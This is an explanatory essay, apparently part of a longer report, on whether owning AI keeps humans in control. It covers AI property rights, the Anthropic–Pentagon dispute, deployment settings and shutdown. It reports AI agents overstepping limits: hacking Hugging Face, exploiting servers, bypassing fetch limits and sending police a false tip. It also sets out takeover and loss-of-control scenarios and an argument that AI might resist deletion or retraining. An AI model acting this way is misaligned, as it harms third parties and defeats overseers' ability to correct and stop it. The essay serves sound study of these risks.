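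The conditions of the test make it hard to say how often agents would behave like this elsewhere. OpenAI had turned off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters for dangerous hacking because the test was about hacking, and neither model had the full safeguards of a public product. Many agents had an impossible task and a lot of time, and OpenAI had trained them to cooperate with other agents in some situations. With the usual filters on, the attack might have failed early. But filters mainly block what a model tries to do, so the models might still have been inclined to cheat. Anthropic has also had this problem, disclosing in October that its own models had worked around restrictions on real websites.

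For such an incident to lead to a takeover in the way Cotra describes, the agents would have to be ones that would work against people for months. The incident gives little evidence of what the July agents would have done if they had seen humans as the main obstacle. When Hugging Face shut them out, some that were still running noticed that their access had stopped working. One guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

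## Whether owning AI keeps humans in charge

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI. The company owned their weights, was paying for their compute and could lawfully have switched them off at any time, but it didn't because it didn't know what they were doing.

Many people still expect ownership to keep humans in charge. They argue that even if AI does all the work, humans will own it, collect the profits and make the final decisions. The strength of this argument depends on what exactly those humans own.

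### Weights, compute, companies and wealth

A person or company can own a model's weights, the compute that runs it, shares in its developer, or the wealth it produces. These often have different owners.

| What people own | Who holds it in 2026 | What it lets them do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, if it keeps them secret, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with their best models; anybody with a copy, if it releases them | Run, retrain or delete the model |
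| Compute | Mostly a few large technology companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta | Supply or refuse the means to run a model |
| The company | Founders, staff, investors and sometimes a non-profit | Choose the directors, who choose the managers |
| The wealth AI produces | Shareholders, staff, suppliers such as the chip designer Nvidia, and governments through taxes | Buy goods, assets and influence |

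The company that owns an AI model may not own the computers that run it. Anthropic owns Claude's weights but rents much of its compute from Amazon and Google, which also own shares in Anthropic. Control of a company doesn't always match share ownership either. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint the board with about 26 per cent of the shares, slightly fewer than Microsoft had. Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes at Meta but owns a much smaller part of its stock.

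The richest 10% of American households own nearly 90% of the stock held by households. If AI shifted most income from wages to profits, humans would still own the machines, but most people would have a claim to very little of the profits that replaced their wages.

A developer that releases a model's weights still has a legal claim to them and can attach a licence, though lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights at all. It might be able to sue a company that broke the terms, but it can't get the copies back. In March 2023 somebody leaked the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta had meant only for approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating.

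Anyone who has a copy of a released model can retrain it, for example to remove its safeguards, and the developer may never find out. So nobody can recall the model, not even the government of the developer's home country. Stopping people from using it would require restricting their compute instead, which gets harder as models of the same ability need less of it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

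A developer that keeps its model's weights secret may still have to fight with customers over how they use the model. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that such surveillance violated people's rights and that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons.

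On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Neither cited any legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, 2026). Formal letters dated 3 March followed. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the Pentagon had never before given this label to an American company. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

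The courts reached opposite conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she observed that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which would be odd if it feared sabotage.

The other case went to a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to MeriTalk, they thought a financial loss to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

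The law in question covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate it to disrupt how it works. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic openly builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also recently disagreed about whether their contract barred Claude's use in a military operation already under way. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

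The majority rejected the claim of retaliation, holding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 20 November it was still waiting for an answer. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

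Anthropic kept control of Claude throughout, and neither court told it to change the model or hand over the weights. The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but that didn't make Anthropic supply it on other terms. Ownership gave the company a real veto over its own product, though the state could make that veto more expensive to use. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and a developer that relied more on government contracts might have given in.

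Both sides in this dispute were human, so people would decide what Claude was for whoever won. But some of the restrictions they were fighting over take effect without a human decision at the time. Lawyers can negotiate an exception to a ban in a contract, whereas a restriction that Anthropic trains into Claude applies when Claude itself declines a task, perhaps in the middle of an operation. Part of the owner's control therefore depends on how reliable the training is.

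An army that depended on such a model would therefore depend on its developer's earlier choices, which the developer might have implemented imperfectly. Removing every restriction would solve that problem for the generals, but it would also remove an obstacle for a leader who wanted to use AI to seize power.

### What shareholders can decide

Shareholders have less direct control over the model than the company does. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, and owning shares in Anthropic doesn't give anyone a vote on it. The constitution sets out how Claude should weigh helpfulness against harm and lists values Claude should respect, such as privacy and political freedom. Amodei says, in a description quoted by the D.C. Circuit, that this training gives Claude an identity, a character and values.

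In a typical American company, shareholders elect directors, who appoint executives. The executives of an AI company approve the principles for a model, and researchers then try to train the model to follow them. Many people own shares only through a pension or an index fund, so the fund's managers vote on their behalf. If someone dislikes how a model treats privacy, selling their shares in the fund won't change the model.

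Shareholders in an airline don't choose its routes, and this rarely troubles them. They can rely on managers who want to keep their jobs, on accountants and on a share price that falls when the company does badly. These checks would weaken if AI systems ran the company and also wrote its accounts, briefed its directors and managed the funds that vote its shares. Shareholders could still receive dividends and hold annual meetings while approving whatever the systems recommended.

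The argument that ownership will protect humans is therefore stronger for income than for control, and even the income is safe only as long as humans own the AI.

### Whether AI could own property

Under current law, an AI system is the property of whoever creates it, as Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. The owner may copy, change or delete it. The system has no legal rights or duties. Anyone who makes a deal with it can break the deal without penalty, and its owner can take whatever it earns.

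Some American states have written this position into law. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals and features of the environment, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and barring them from owning property, holding bank accounts, managing companies or marrying.

A ban on AI personhood may not be enough, because a company is already a legal person and software might direct one. The law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to do this in 2014. A founder sets up a limited liability company with an operating agreement that requires it to follow a certain program's decisions. The founder puts money into the company and then resigns as its only member, which leaves it with no human owner. The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, as the program directs.

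Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for a few months, though two such companies might avoid this by becoming each other's only member. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argued in 2018 that other kinds of company would work too. He doubted that lawmakers would close the loophole, because states and countries compete to register companies. Critics reply that courts would refuse to recognise an arrangement so far from what legislators intended.

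Ohio's bill would address this more directly than the laws in Idaho and Utah, because it would stop AI from managing a company. But a company can register in another state or abroad. An AI system could also skip the legal tricks and pay a person to hold the money. The law makes it harder for AI to hold wealth openly and rely on the courts to protect it, but can't guarantee that all wealth stays under human direction.

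### The case for letting AI own and contract

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, the philosopher who also co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*, think the law should move in the opposite direction. They argue that treating capable AI systems as property pushes humans and AI systems towards conflict. If a system shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals and the owner could replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, the owner gains by deleting or retraining it, and the law supports that choice. A capable system could foresee this and try to prevent it. It would have reason to fear its owner and everyone who might help the owner, including the police and the army.

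Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AI systems, each treated as a single player. Humans attack by shutting the systems down, retraining them or taking total control of them, while the systems attack by stopping humans from pursuing humans' goals. A side that attacks has reason to disable the other permanently, because a weakened opponent could strike back.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
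|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | Humans 1,000, AI 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AI 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if both stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

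A peace treaty between humans and AI wouldn't help, because if one side destroyed the other, no court would be left to enforce it. Threatening AI systems with punishment wouldn't help much either, since they already expect their owners to switch them off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt the value of a right not to be switched off. Such a right would benefit AI at humans' expense, so the systems would expect humans to withdraw it later.

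Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, all of which companies already have. A system could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Both sides would gain from a bargain of that size, and a court could enforce it. In their game-theory model, each round of honest trade earns each side 3 points, while a successful attack earns the attacker 5,000 points once and ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, trade has earned each side 5,001 points, more than the attack would have. They stress that the numbers are only illustrative.

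Even then, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking than by trading, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and think legal rights would help each side expect peace from the other. Their payoffs can be used to calculate how confident of peace each side would need to be.

| What each side would earn from lasting trade | Rounds of trade | How likely the other side must be to keep trading |
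|---|---|---|
| 5,001 | 1,667 | More than 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | More than 50% |
| 9,000 | 3,000 | More than 20% |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | More than about 4% |

If trade were only slightly more valuable than conquest, it would therefore keep the peace only between parties that trusted each other almost completely. If it were several times more valuable, they would need much less trust.

The result also depends on how much each side values later gains. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than immediate ones, and suggest that if it were included, more rounds would generally be needed. But if each round counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, trading for ever is worth only 3,000, and no number of rounds makes it better than a successful attack. Humans who expected AI to become far stronger within a few years might discount that heavily,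 because they couldn't count on it still wanting to trade. Cooperation also requires that neither side knows when the last round will come, since otherwise a side would do better to attack just before the end.

### What humans would have to sell

Peaceful trade between humans and AI lasts only while humans have something to offer. They could sell land and other resources only once, so in the long run their work would have to be worth something to AI.

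Salib and Goldstein think AI might benefit from hiring people, even if AI were better at everything. They give the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300. The lawyer hires the accountant anyway, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI system whose goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, so that it could spend all its computing power on primes.

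The argument depends on what AI is short of. If it is short of chips, hiring people makes sense because people don't need chips, but if it is short of energy, people compete with it, because keeping them alive takes energy. Salib and Goldstein say that in this case AI would have reason to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. For now, AI depends on people for building and repairs, so their work has obvious value. The proposal is therefore most likely to work in the near future, and much less likely to work once robots can do the same jobs.

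The proposal is also meant to prevent a war, which is different from keeping humans in charge. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems the right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their workings private, because each could upset the balance. They take no firm position on whether AI should vote. But systems that could own property and sign contracts could buy land, companies and advertising, so they might gain a great deal of influence without attacking anyone.

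### Whether AI owners would defend everyone's property

Guive Assadi's argument for letting AIs own property, in *The case for AI property rights*, doesn't depend on human work staying valuable. He asks why the other 49 American states don't take everything Alaskans own, which he values at about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and would easily win a civil war. His main answer is that people everywhere would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. He points to the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish private trade between 1918 and 1921, which ended in economic collapse.

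Assadi argues that AI systems with property would have a reason not to rob humans. If some of them did, each would risk being robbed later by a stronger group. Even if humans lived off their investments and did no useful work, AI systems with property would still protect them in order to protect themselves. A system that owned nothing would have no such reason, and might be inclined to side with other systems against the people who own them all.

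He adds that paying AI systems would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment, because only a well-aligned system would choose to repay the cost of its training. But companies might prefer the present arrangement, in which they keep everything their systems earn.

Assadi admits two main exceptions. A single system that became far stronger than everyone else would face no threat from others, and systems that could cooperate almost perfectly wouldn't need property rights to avoid conflict with each other. He thought an explosion in AI ability driven by software alone had only a 5 to 10 per cent chance of happening, and expected AI to enter the economy gradually, in many different forms.

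Both exceptions look more likely now than when he last edited the essay, in January 2026. Since then, AI has begun to speed up AI research, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves within days. But nearly all of those agents were copies of one model trying to pass the same test, so they had far less to disagree about than rival owners would.

One of Assadi's own historical cases raises a further difficulty for his argument. In the 1830s the United States drove the Cherokees off their land despite treaties. Assadi blames racist ideology and weak policing, and says the decision hurt the United States because other tribes then had less reason to trust its offers. But American settlers went on buying and selling land with confidence. A society can rob one clearly marked group while keeping property secure for everyone else, and few distinctions would be clearer than the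 one between humans and machines. Assadi's argument is strongest if AI systems and people own property jointly, through companies and funds that make their shares hard to separate.

### The decline of the landed aristocracy

Humans might also lose their position without anyone breaking the law. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge grants the optimists that humans begin with all the capital, that change comes gradually and that the rule of law survives. He still expects humans to lose control, and compares them with Europe's landowning aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution.

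As industry grew, aristocrats went from dominating politics to being a minor force within 100 to 200 years, in many countries without any violence. They had started out owning most of the capital, at a time when the new factories and railways needed huge investments. Millidge argues that they declined partly because capital changed its form. Land brought in a steady return that nobody could increase very much, while factories were riskier but could grow enormously, so industrialists who started with far less overtook the landowners. AI may similarly create new kinds of capital, such as compute and AI systems, and the owners of most of today's assets won't necessarily own those.

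Modern investors can protect themselves better than a duke could. An index fund buys new companies as they join the stock market, so its owner doesn't have to foresee which will matter. But the fund helps only if the most valuable assets are for sale to the public. Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, and companies run by AI might never need to.

The aristocrats also lost power to other humans, who could vote, strike and staff an army. In Britain, the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911 because an elected government had enough support to take it away. The comparison shows that owning capital that has become less important to the economy is poor protection for a ruling class. Whether AI systems could push their owners aside in the same way depends on whether they could gain comparable influence over governments.

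### How quickly AI-held wealth could overtake human wealth

An invented illustration shows what could happen if AI were allowed to own property and earned more than people did. Suppose AI systems hold 1 per cent of all wealth and humans 99 per cent. AI-held wealth grows 15 per cent a year after inflation, and human wealth grows 5 per cent. The time until they are equal is:

*years = ln(human wealth ÷ AI wealth) ÷ ln((1 + AI growth) ÷ (1 + human growth))*

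If AI systems started with 1 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grew 15 per cent a year while human wealth grew 5 per cent, they would hold half of it after about 50 years (ln(99) ÷ ln(1.15 ÷ 1.05)) and about 90 per cent after 75. Human wealth would also grow more than elevenfold in the first 50 years.

| AI's share at the start | AI growth per year | Human growth per year | Years until equal |
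|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 5% | About 50 |
| 0.1% | 15% | 5% | About 76 |
| 10% | 15% | 5% | About 24 |
| 1% | 25% | 5% | About 26 |
| 1% | 10% | 5% | About 99 |
| 1% | 15% | 12% | About 174 |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | Never |

The starting share affects the date of the crossing less than human growth does. Cutting the share to a tenth delays the crossing by about 25 years, while raising human growth from 5 to 12 per cent delays it by more than a century.

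AI-held wealth could grow faster than human wealth because people spend much of their income on food, housing and holidays, whereas an AI system could reinvest nearly all of its income. AI might also choose better investments, or have access to some that people can't buy. The gap would disappear if people owned the same assets and reinvested as much. A government could also close it by taxing AI-held wealth at about 8.7 per cent a year, which would reduce that wealth's annual growth from 15 per cent to 5.

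A growth gap of ten percentage points is unlikely to last unchanged for 50 years. The illustration also assumes that somebody enforces property rights throughout. If a government could confiscate the AI systems' wealth in year 30, or the systems could seize everyone else's, the date when AI wealth overtakes human wealth would matter little. Control also need not change hands when the two are equal. AI systems might buy decisive influence over the courts and the army with a tenth of the wealth, or humans might still command both after their own share had fallen that low.

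### Ways for citizens to share control of capital

If most income came from capital, governments would have to decide how much of that capital ordinary people should control. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they would give ordinary people. It compares only what a government might do with tax revenue, not how much it could raise.

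| Proposal | What citizens get | How they can influence the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | They can't |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | By voting for politicians, who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A share of the income from capital the government owns | Through the government, which also has a shareholder's rights |
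| Universal basic capital | Shares or other assets of their own | With their own votes as shareholders |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Valuable equipment of their own | By redirecting it, shutting it down or destroying it |

People who worry about basic income point out that it lasts only as long as the state is willing to pay it and able to make companies contribute. They add that people whose work had lost its value couldn't strike to defend it. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, because rich countries already spend heavily on people whose work earns little, especially the elderly. That is fair, though pensioners vote and have strong allies in younger workers, nearly all of whom expect to become pensioners themselves.

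A wealth fund or a personal shareholding keeps paying if a company moves abroad, which a tax may not. Neither form of ownership is always better at keeping humans in charge. A democratic state's fund that used its votes forcefully might influence companies more than millions of small shareholders who didn't coordinate. But it would also give whoever ran the government a great deal of economic power, on top of the army and the police.

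Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might not be enough for governments to hand out cash and let people buy shares if they want them. People might save too little or invest badly. Widespread ownership might protect everybody, including those who chose not to buy, from a few very rich owners. And a large fund might get better terms than small investors, or access to companies they can't buy into.

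All these proposals except kill switches give people claims that someone else has to honour. A government has to send the payment, for example, or a court has to make a company count its shareholders' votes. The proposals also don't solve the earlier problem, because a citizen with a few shares in every AI company would still have no direct say over any model's values.

Kill switches are different because they work on the machines themselves. Trammell and Ho compare them to a strike, because people could still stop some of the work even though robots would be doing it. They admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that building ways to destroy vital infrastructure would carry immense risks. A switch would also have to work when somebody needed it, and in an economy that ran on AI, robots might be the ones inspecting it.

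## How AI is deployed, and whether humans could take control back

A kill switch is most useful where an AI system could do serious damage before anyone stopped it by other means. The potential damage depends on the setting in which the system is deployed as well as on its abilities. Stix and colleagues think governments should focus on the setting for now. Researchers still disagree about which abilities could lead to a loss of control, and how strong each would have to be, but an owner can already decide what a system is allowed to access.

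The most important features of a setting are how critical it is, what the AI system can access, and what it has permission to do. In a critical setting, a failure would do severe harm, and events move so fast, or affect one another in so many ways, that a fault can spread before people respond. Access and permission are separate. A system may be able to open a social media site without having permission to post there, or have permission to post but no way to reach the site. It can't post in either case as long as the limits on its permissions are enforced, and telling it not to post is much weaker protection than withholding the password.

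Whether an AI system is in a high-stakes setting depends as much on what it is used for as on where it is deployed. Stix and colleagues compare two systems used by the same army, one that transcribes old records and one that helps choose targets. Only the targeting system is in a high-stakes setting.

### One model in three settings

Suppose three organisations run identical copies of a model with a single flaw. When a rule stops the model from finishing a task, it sometimes looks for a way round the rule.

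| | Customer-service chat | Power grid | AI company's own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer questions about parcels | Match supply to demand across a region | Write and test code for the next model |
| Access | Order records and a refund tool | Sensors, switches and power station controls | Source code, model weights and thousands of chips |
| Permissions | Refund up to £50 at a time | Redirect power and disconnect districts | Start experiments and edit training code |
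| What the flaw might do | Pay a £200 refund in four parts | Override a safety limit and overload a line | Disable a slow security check, or weaken a test the next model has to pass |
| Time to prevent lasting harm | Weeks | Minutes | Unclear, because the damage may not show for months |

The shop loses some money. A manager can switch the model off the same afternoon and ask staff to answer the messages.

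The grid operator has far less time. On 14 August 2003 a software bug silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, so the operators didn't know that their power lines were failing. The failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost electricity. A hidden fault in a critical setting was enough to let this happen, even though the software had no goals and resisted nobody. Engineers restored most of the supply within a few days, partly because they still knew how to run the grid themselves.

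An AI model working inside an AI company could do harm without any immediate sign such as a blackout, which is part of the danger. A change to the training code could affect every later model, including those that other organisations put in charge of power grids. The model also works close to its own weights and a great deal of compute, which is most of what it would need to run copies of itself without permission. Stix and colleagues therefore count AI research as a high-stakes setting, along with the armed forces and critical infrastructure.

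Each organisation could make the same flawed model safer without retraining it. The shop could cap refunds per customer. The grid operator could let the model recommend actions and have an engineer carry them out, or install separate hardware that prevents lines from being overloaded. The AI company could require a second person to approve changes to training code. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the access and permissions its task needs, after considering what else these would allow it to do. They also warn that advanced systems might persuade poorly informed staff to grant more.

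Restricting each system separately may not be enough. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a method from safety engineering that treats an organisation as a set of control loops. They point out that the whole can become dangerous even if every AI system in it works exactly as its developers trained it to. For example, one system might lower electricity prices to use up spare power while another reacted by starting thousands of machines at once, and together they could overload the grid.

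### The state of vulnerability

All these precautions make a system slower or less useful, so competitors have a reason to drop them. Stix and colleagues build their main argument on this pressure:

1. AI systems will keep improving, including at the things that could help them escape control.
2. Owners will gain more and more by using them in critical settings, with broad access and permissions, and those who hold back will fall behind.
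3. Society will therefore reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some system has, or could get for itself, everything it would need to cause a loss of control if something went wrong.
4. Sooner or later something will go wrong, because the system is misaligned or because it malfunctions.

Even a perfectly aligned system could malfunction. When people asked early versions of GPT about the word "SolidGoldMagikarp", the models explained the word "distribute" instead, because "SolidGoldMagikarp" had rarely appeared in their training data. Nobody could have predicted that fault, and Stix and colleagues think it would be extraordinarily difficult to prove that a system had no others. They conclude that society is very unlikely to avoid a loss of control indefinitely. A long period without incident would offer little reassurance, because people might not know whether their safeguards were working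 or had not yet been tested.

Simple arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose each of 1,000 critical deployments has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a disastrous fault. The chance of at least one disaster is about 10 per cent in a year and 63 per cent in ten years. But if engineers learned from smaller failures and halved the risk every year, the chance of a disaster ever happening would be only about 18 per cent. Aviation improved somewhat like this, and now has far fewer fatal accidents per flight than in the 1950s despite much more traffic. Whether disaster is nearly certain therefore depends on whether safety improves faster than deployment spreads. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control may still be safe while it widens, or may already be too large even if it stays the same.

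The argument also depends on its third step more than it seems to. By definition, a society is in a state of vulnerability if a fault would be enough to cause a loss of control, so the question is whether people would ever let a single fault have that effect. Most faults wouldn't be enough. A misaligned system might resist repair, but one that misreads a word doesn't, so that kind of malfunction could last only if people depended on the system too heavily to switch it off.

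Competition doesn't always override caution either. Hospitals have adopted AI slowly where mistakes could lead to lawsuits, and Stix and colleagues themselves want people to keep AI out of direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. They also advise assuming the worst when nobody can prove a system safe, which is sensible for planning but isn't evidence that the worst will happen.

The argument is a strong reason to expect serious AI accidents in critical settings, but a much weaker reason to expect dethronement, because Stix and colleagues' definition of loss of control includes disasters that people could still reverse at great cost.

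### How far high-stakes deployment has gone

Among critical settings, AI deployment has gone furthest in AI research. Leading developers use agents heavily in their own work, which has probably helped double the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not make them highly resistant to removal.

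Most government use is more ordinary. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to United States federal agencies for a dollar, and officials use such tools largely to search, summarise and draft. A single mistake in many of these tasks does little harm. But an official who decides a benefit claim from an AI summary has handed part of the decision to the software, even if it isn't authorised to approve anything.

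Armed forces have moved closer to using AI when the stakes are high. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and in December it opened a platform that offered commercial AI models to about three million staff. The Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over the use of Claude in military operations. American policy requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons. It doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

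Infrastructure operators have long used machine learning to forecast demand and predict which equipment will fail. Giving a language model direct control is a bigger step. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and other countries advised operators of industrial equipment not to rely on language models for safety decisions, and to keep people able to take over. The advice isn't binding, but it fits the caution of engineers in this sector, who would have to answer for a blackout.

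Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of restraint in the use of AI. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should make such decisions. Russia has made no equivalent public commitment.

The agreement between Biden and Xi has no inspections and barely covers the systems that inform a decision. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. If a leader had ten minutes to act on an AI system's assessment and nobody could question that assessment, the leader would formally be in control but would be much less likely to catch such an error.

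### Anthropic's disclosure of October 2026

Good evidence of how much access matters comes from tests that touched the outside world. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that Claude should not have taken:

- It used a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
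- It got at data that the owner had put behind a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to get round the limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company described the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less serious than the break-ins its models had carried out in earlier tests. Claude used one form to send the police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder, according to a Ukrainian news article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*.

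Claude took these actions mostly to finish its task, much like the imaginary model that splits a refund into four parts. That is far from trying to gain power, but the same habit would be dangerous in a system that ran a power grid. Сизов also reports that Anthropic considers its alignment training still insufficient for skills such as searching the web and operating a computer, which are the skills agents use most.

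*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can monitor its agents. This is a good example of what Stix and colleagues recommend, because Anthropic could remove access at once, while changing the model's inclinations might take months. But the restriction makes the tests less realistic, and it doesn't cover the agents that customers run.

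An AI can easily end up with access that people didn't intend, as earlier incidents show. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four hacking tests in which Claude broke into real systems. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. In a sealed network, the same commands would have reached only practice machines.

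The UK AI Security Institute had instead turned on internet access deliberately when it tested Claude Mythos 5. This was its standard practice at the time, but no longer is. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. All these models were running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general releases, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

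Since the summer, Anthropic has also added a program that watches for attempts to escape a test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the program blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This small automatic shutdown works because Anthropic runs the model on machines it controls.

### What a shutdown needs

To shut down a system that has spread further, someone would have to notice the problem, and someone would need the authority to act. They would have to be able to reach every copy that matters, and they would need a way to manage without the system that is less bad than leaving it on. Dependence and dispersed copies make all four conditions harder to meet.

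| What a shutdown needs | How dependence weakens it | How dispersed copies weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Few people can still judge the system's work without its help | Some copies run where nobody is looking |
| Authority | Firms and voters who rely on the system oppose the order | Copies are in countries whose governments disagree |
| Reach | The system shares computers with essential services | One missed copy can start again |
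| A tolerable alternative | The staff, skills and older equipment have gone | Disconnecting whole networks hurts everyone who uses them |

Developers have been slow to **notice** break-ins by their agents, even when the records were in their own files. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack to discover that its own agents were responsible. One of Anthropic's four break-ins happened in January 2026, but a search of about 141,000 records in July missed it, and the company found it only in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about the past, but agents running on somebody else's computers would leave no such records with their developer, and a copy of Claude reviewing the records might miss what another copy had hidden.

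Delay matters because software can multiply. If a rogue system doubled its copies every day, it would have about 1,000 after ten days and a million after twenty. A shortage of chips would slow that down, but the comparison shows why a shutdown that works in the second week might fail in the third. People regain control only if:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to reach the copies < time until the system can survive the attempt*

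Humans had both the **authority and reach** to withdraw AI models in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it therefore had to "abruptly disable" both models for all customers. The OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) classifies the case as a hazard because no harm had yet occurred. So a government can stop a model before a disaster, and a developer can withdraw one quickly.

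But this was an easy case. One company held the weights and obeyed the order, the models were days or weeks old, customers could switch to other models, and none of the withdrawn models resisted. An order to withdraw a model whose weights anyone could download would have had much less effect.

**A tolerable alternative** is already harder for some users to find. When President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, he gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. The government was calling the company a security risk, yet it judged that leaving Claude in place for months was better than removing it overnight. Rival models were available then. If every supplier's model shared the same fault, switching wouldn't help, and the choice would be between a dangerous system and no system.

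Handing work to AI doesn't by itself make a loss of control permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people may keep the right to decide, a usable replacement for the AI, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Each of these costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. For example, an electricity company might pay to train engineers to run the grid by hand, and to have them do it for one weekend a year, but never need to shut its AI down.

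### Emergency plans and last resorts

In RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined how people might respond to a loss of control over AI, looking at how other dangerous industries prepare for emergencies. They divided the task into detecting a problem, warning people who can act, and containing the damage. They found that developers and governments lacked a shared understanding of what counts as a loss of control and when to raise the alarm, and advised them to agree on plans and responsibilities beforehand.

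These recommendations are modest, and most would also help with an ordinary accident. The events of 2026 make them look sensible, because the slow part in each case was finding out what had happened. Governments have begun to treat the subject as an emergency matter. On 30 September 2026, METR's president told a United States Senate subcommittee on disaster management about the year's incidents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

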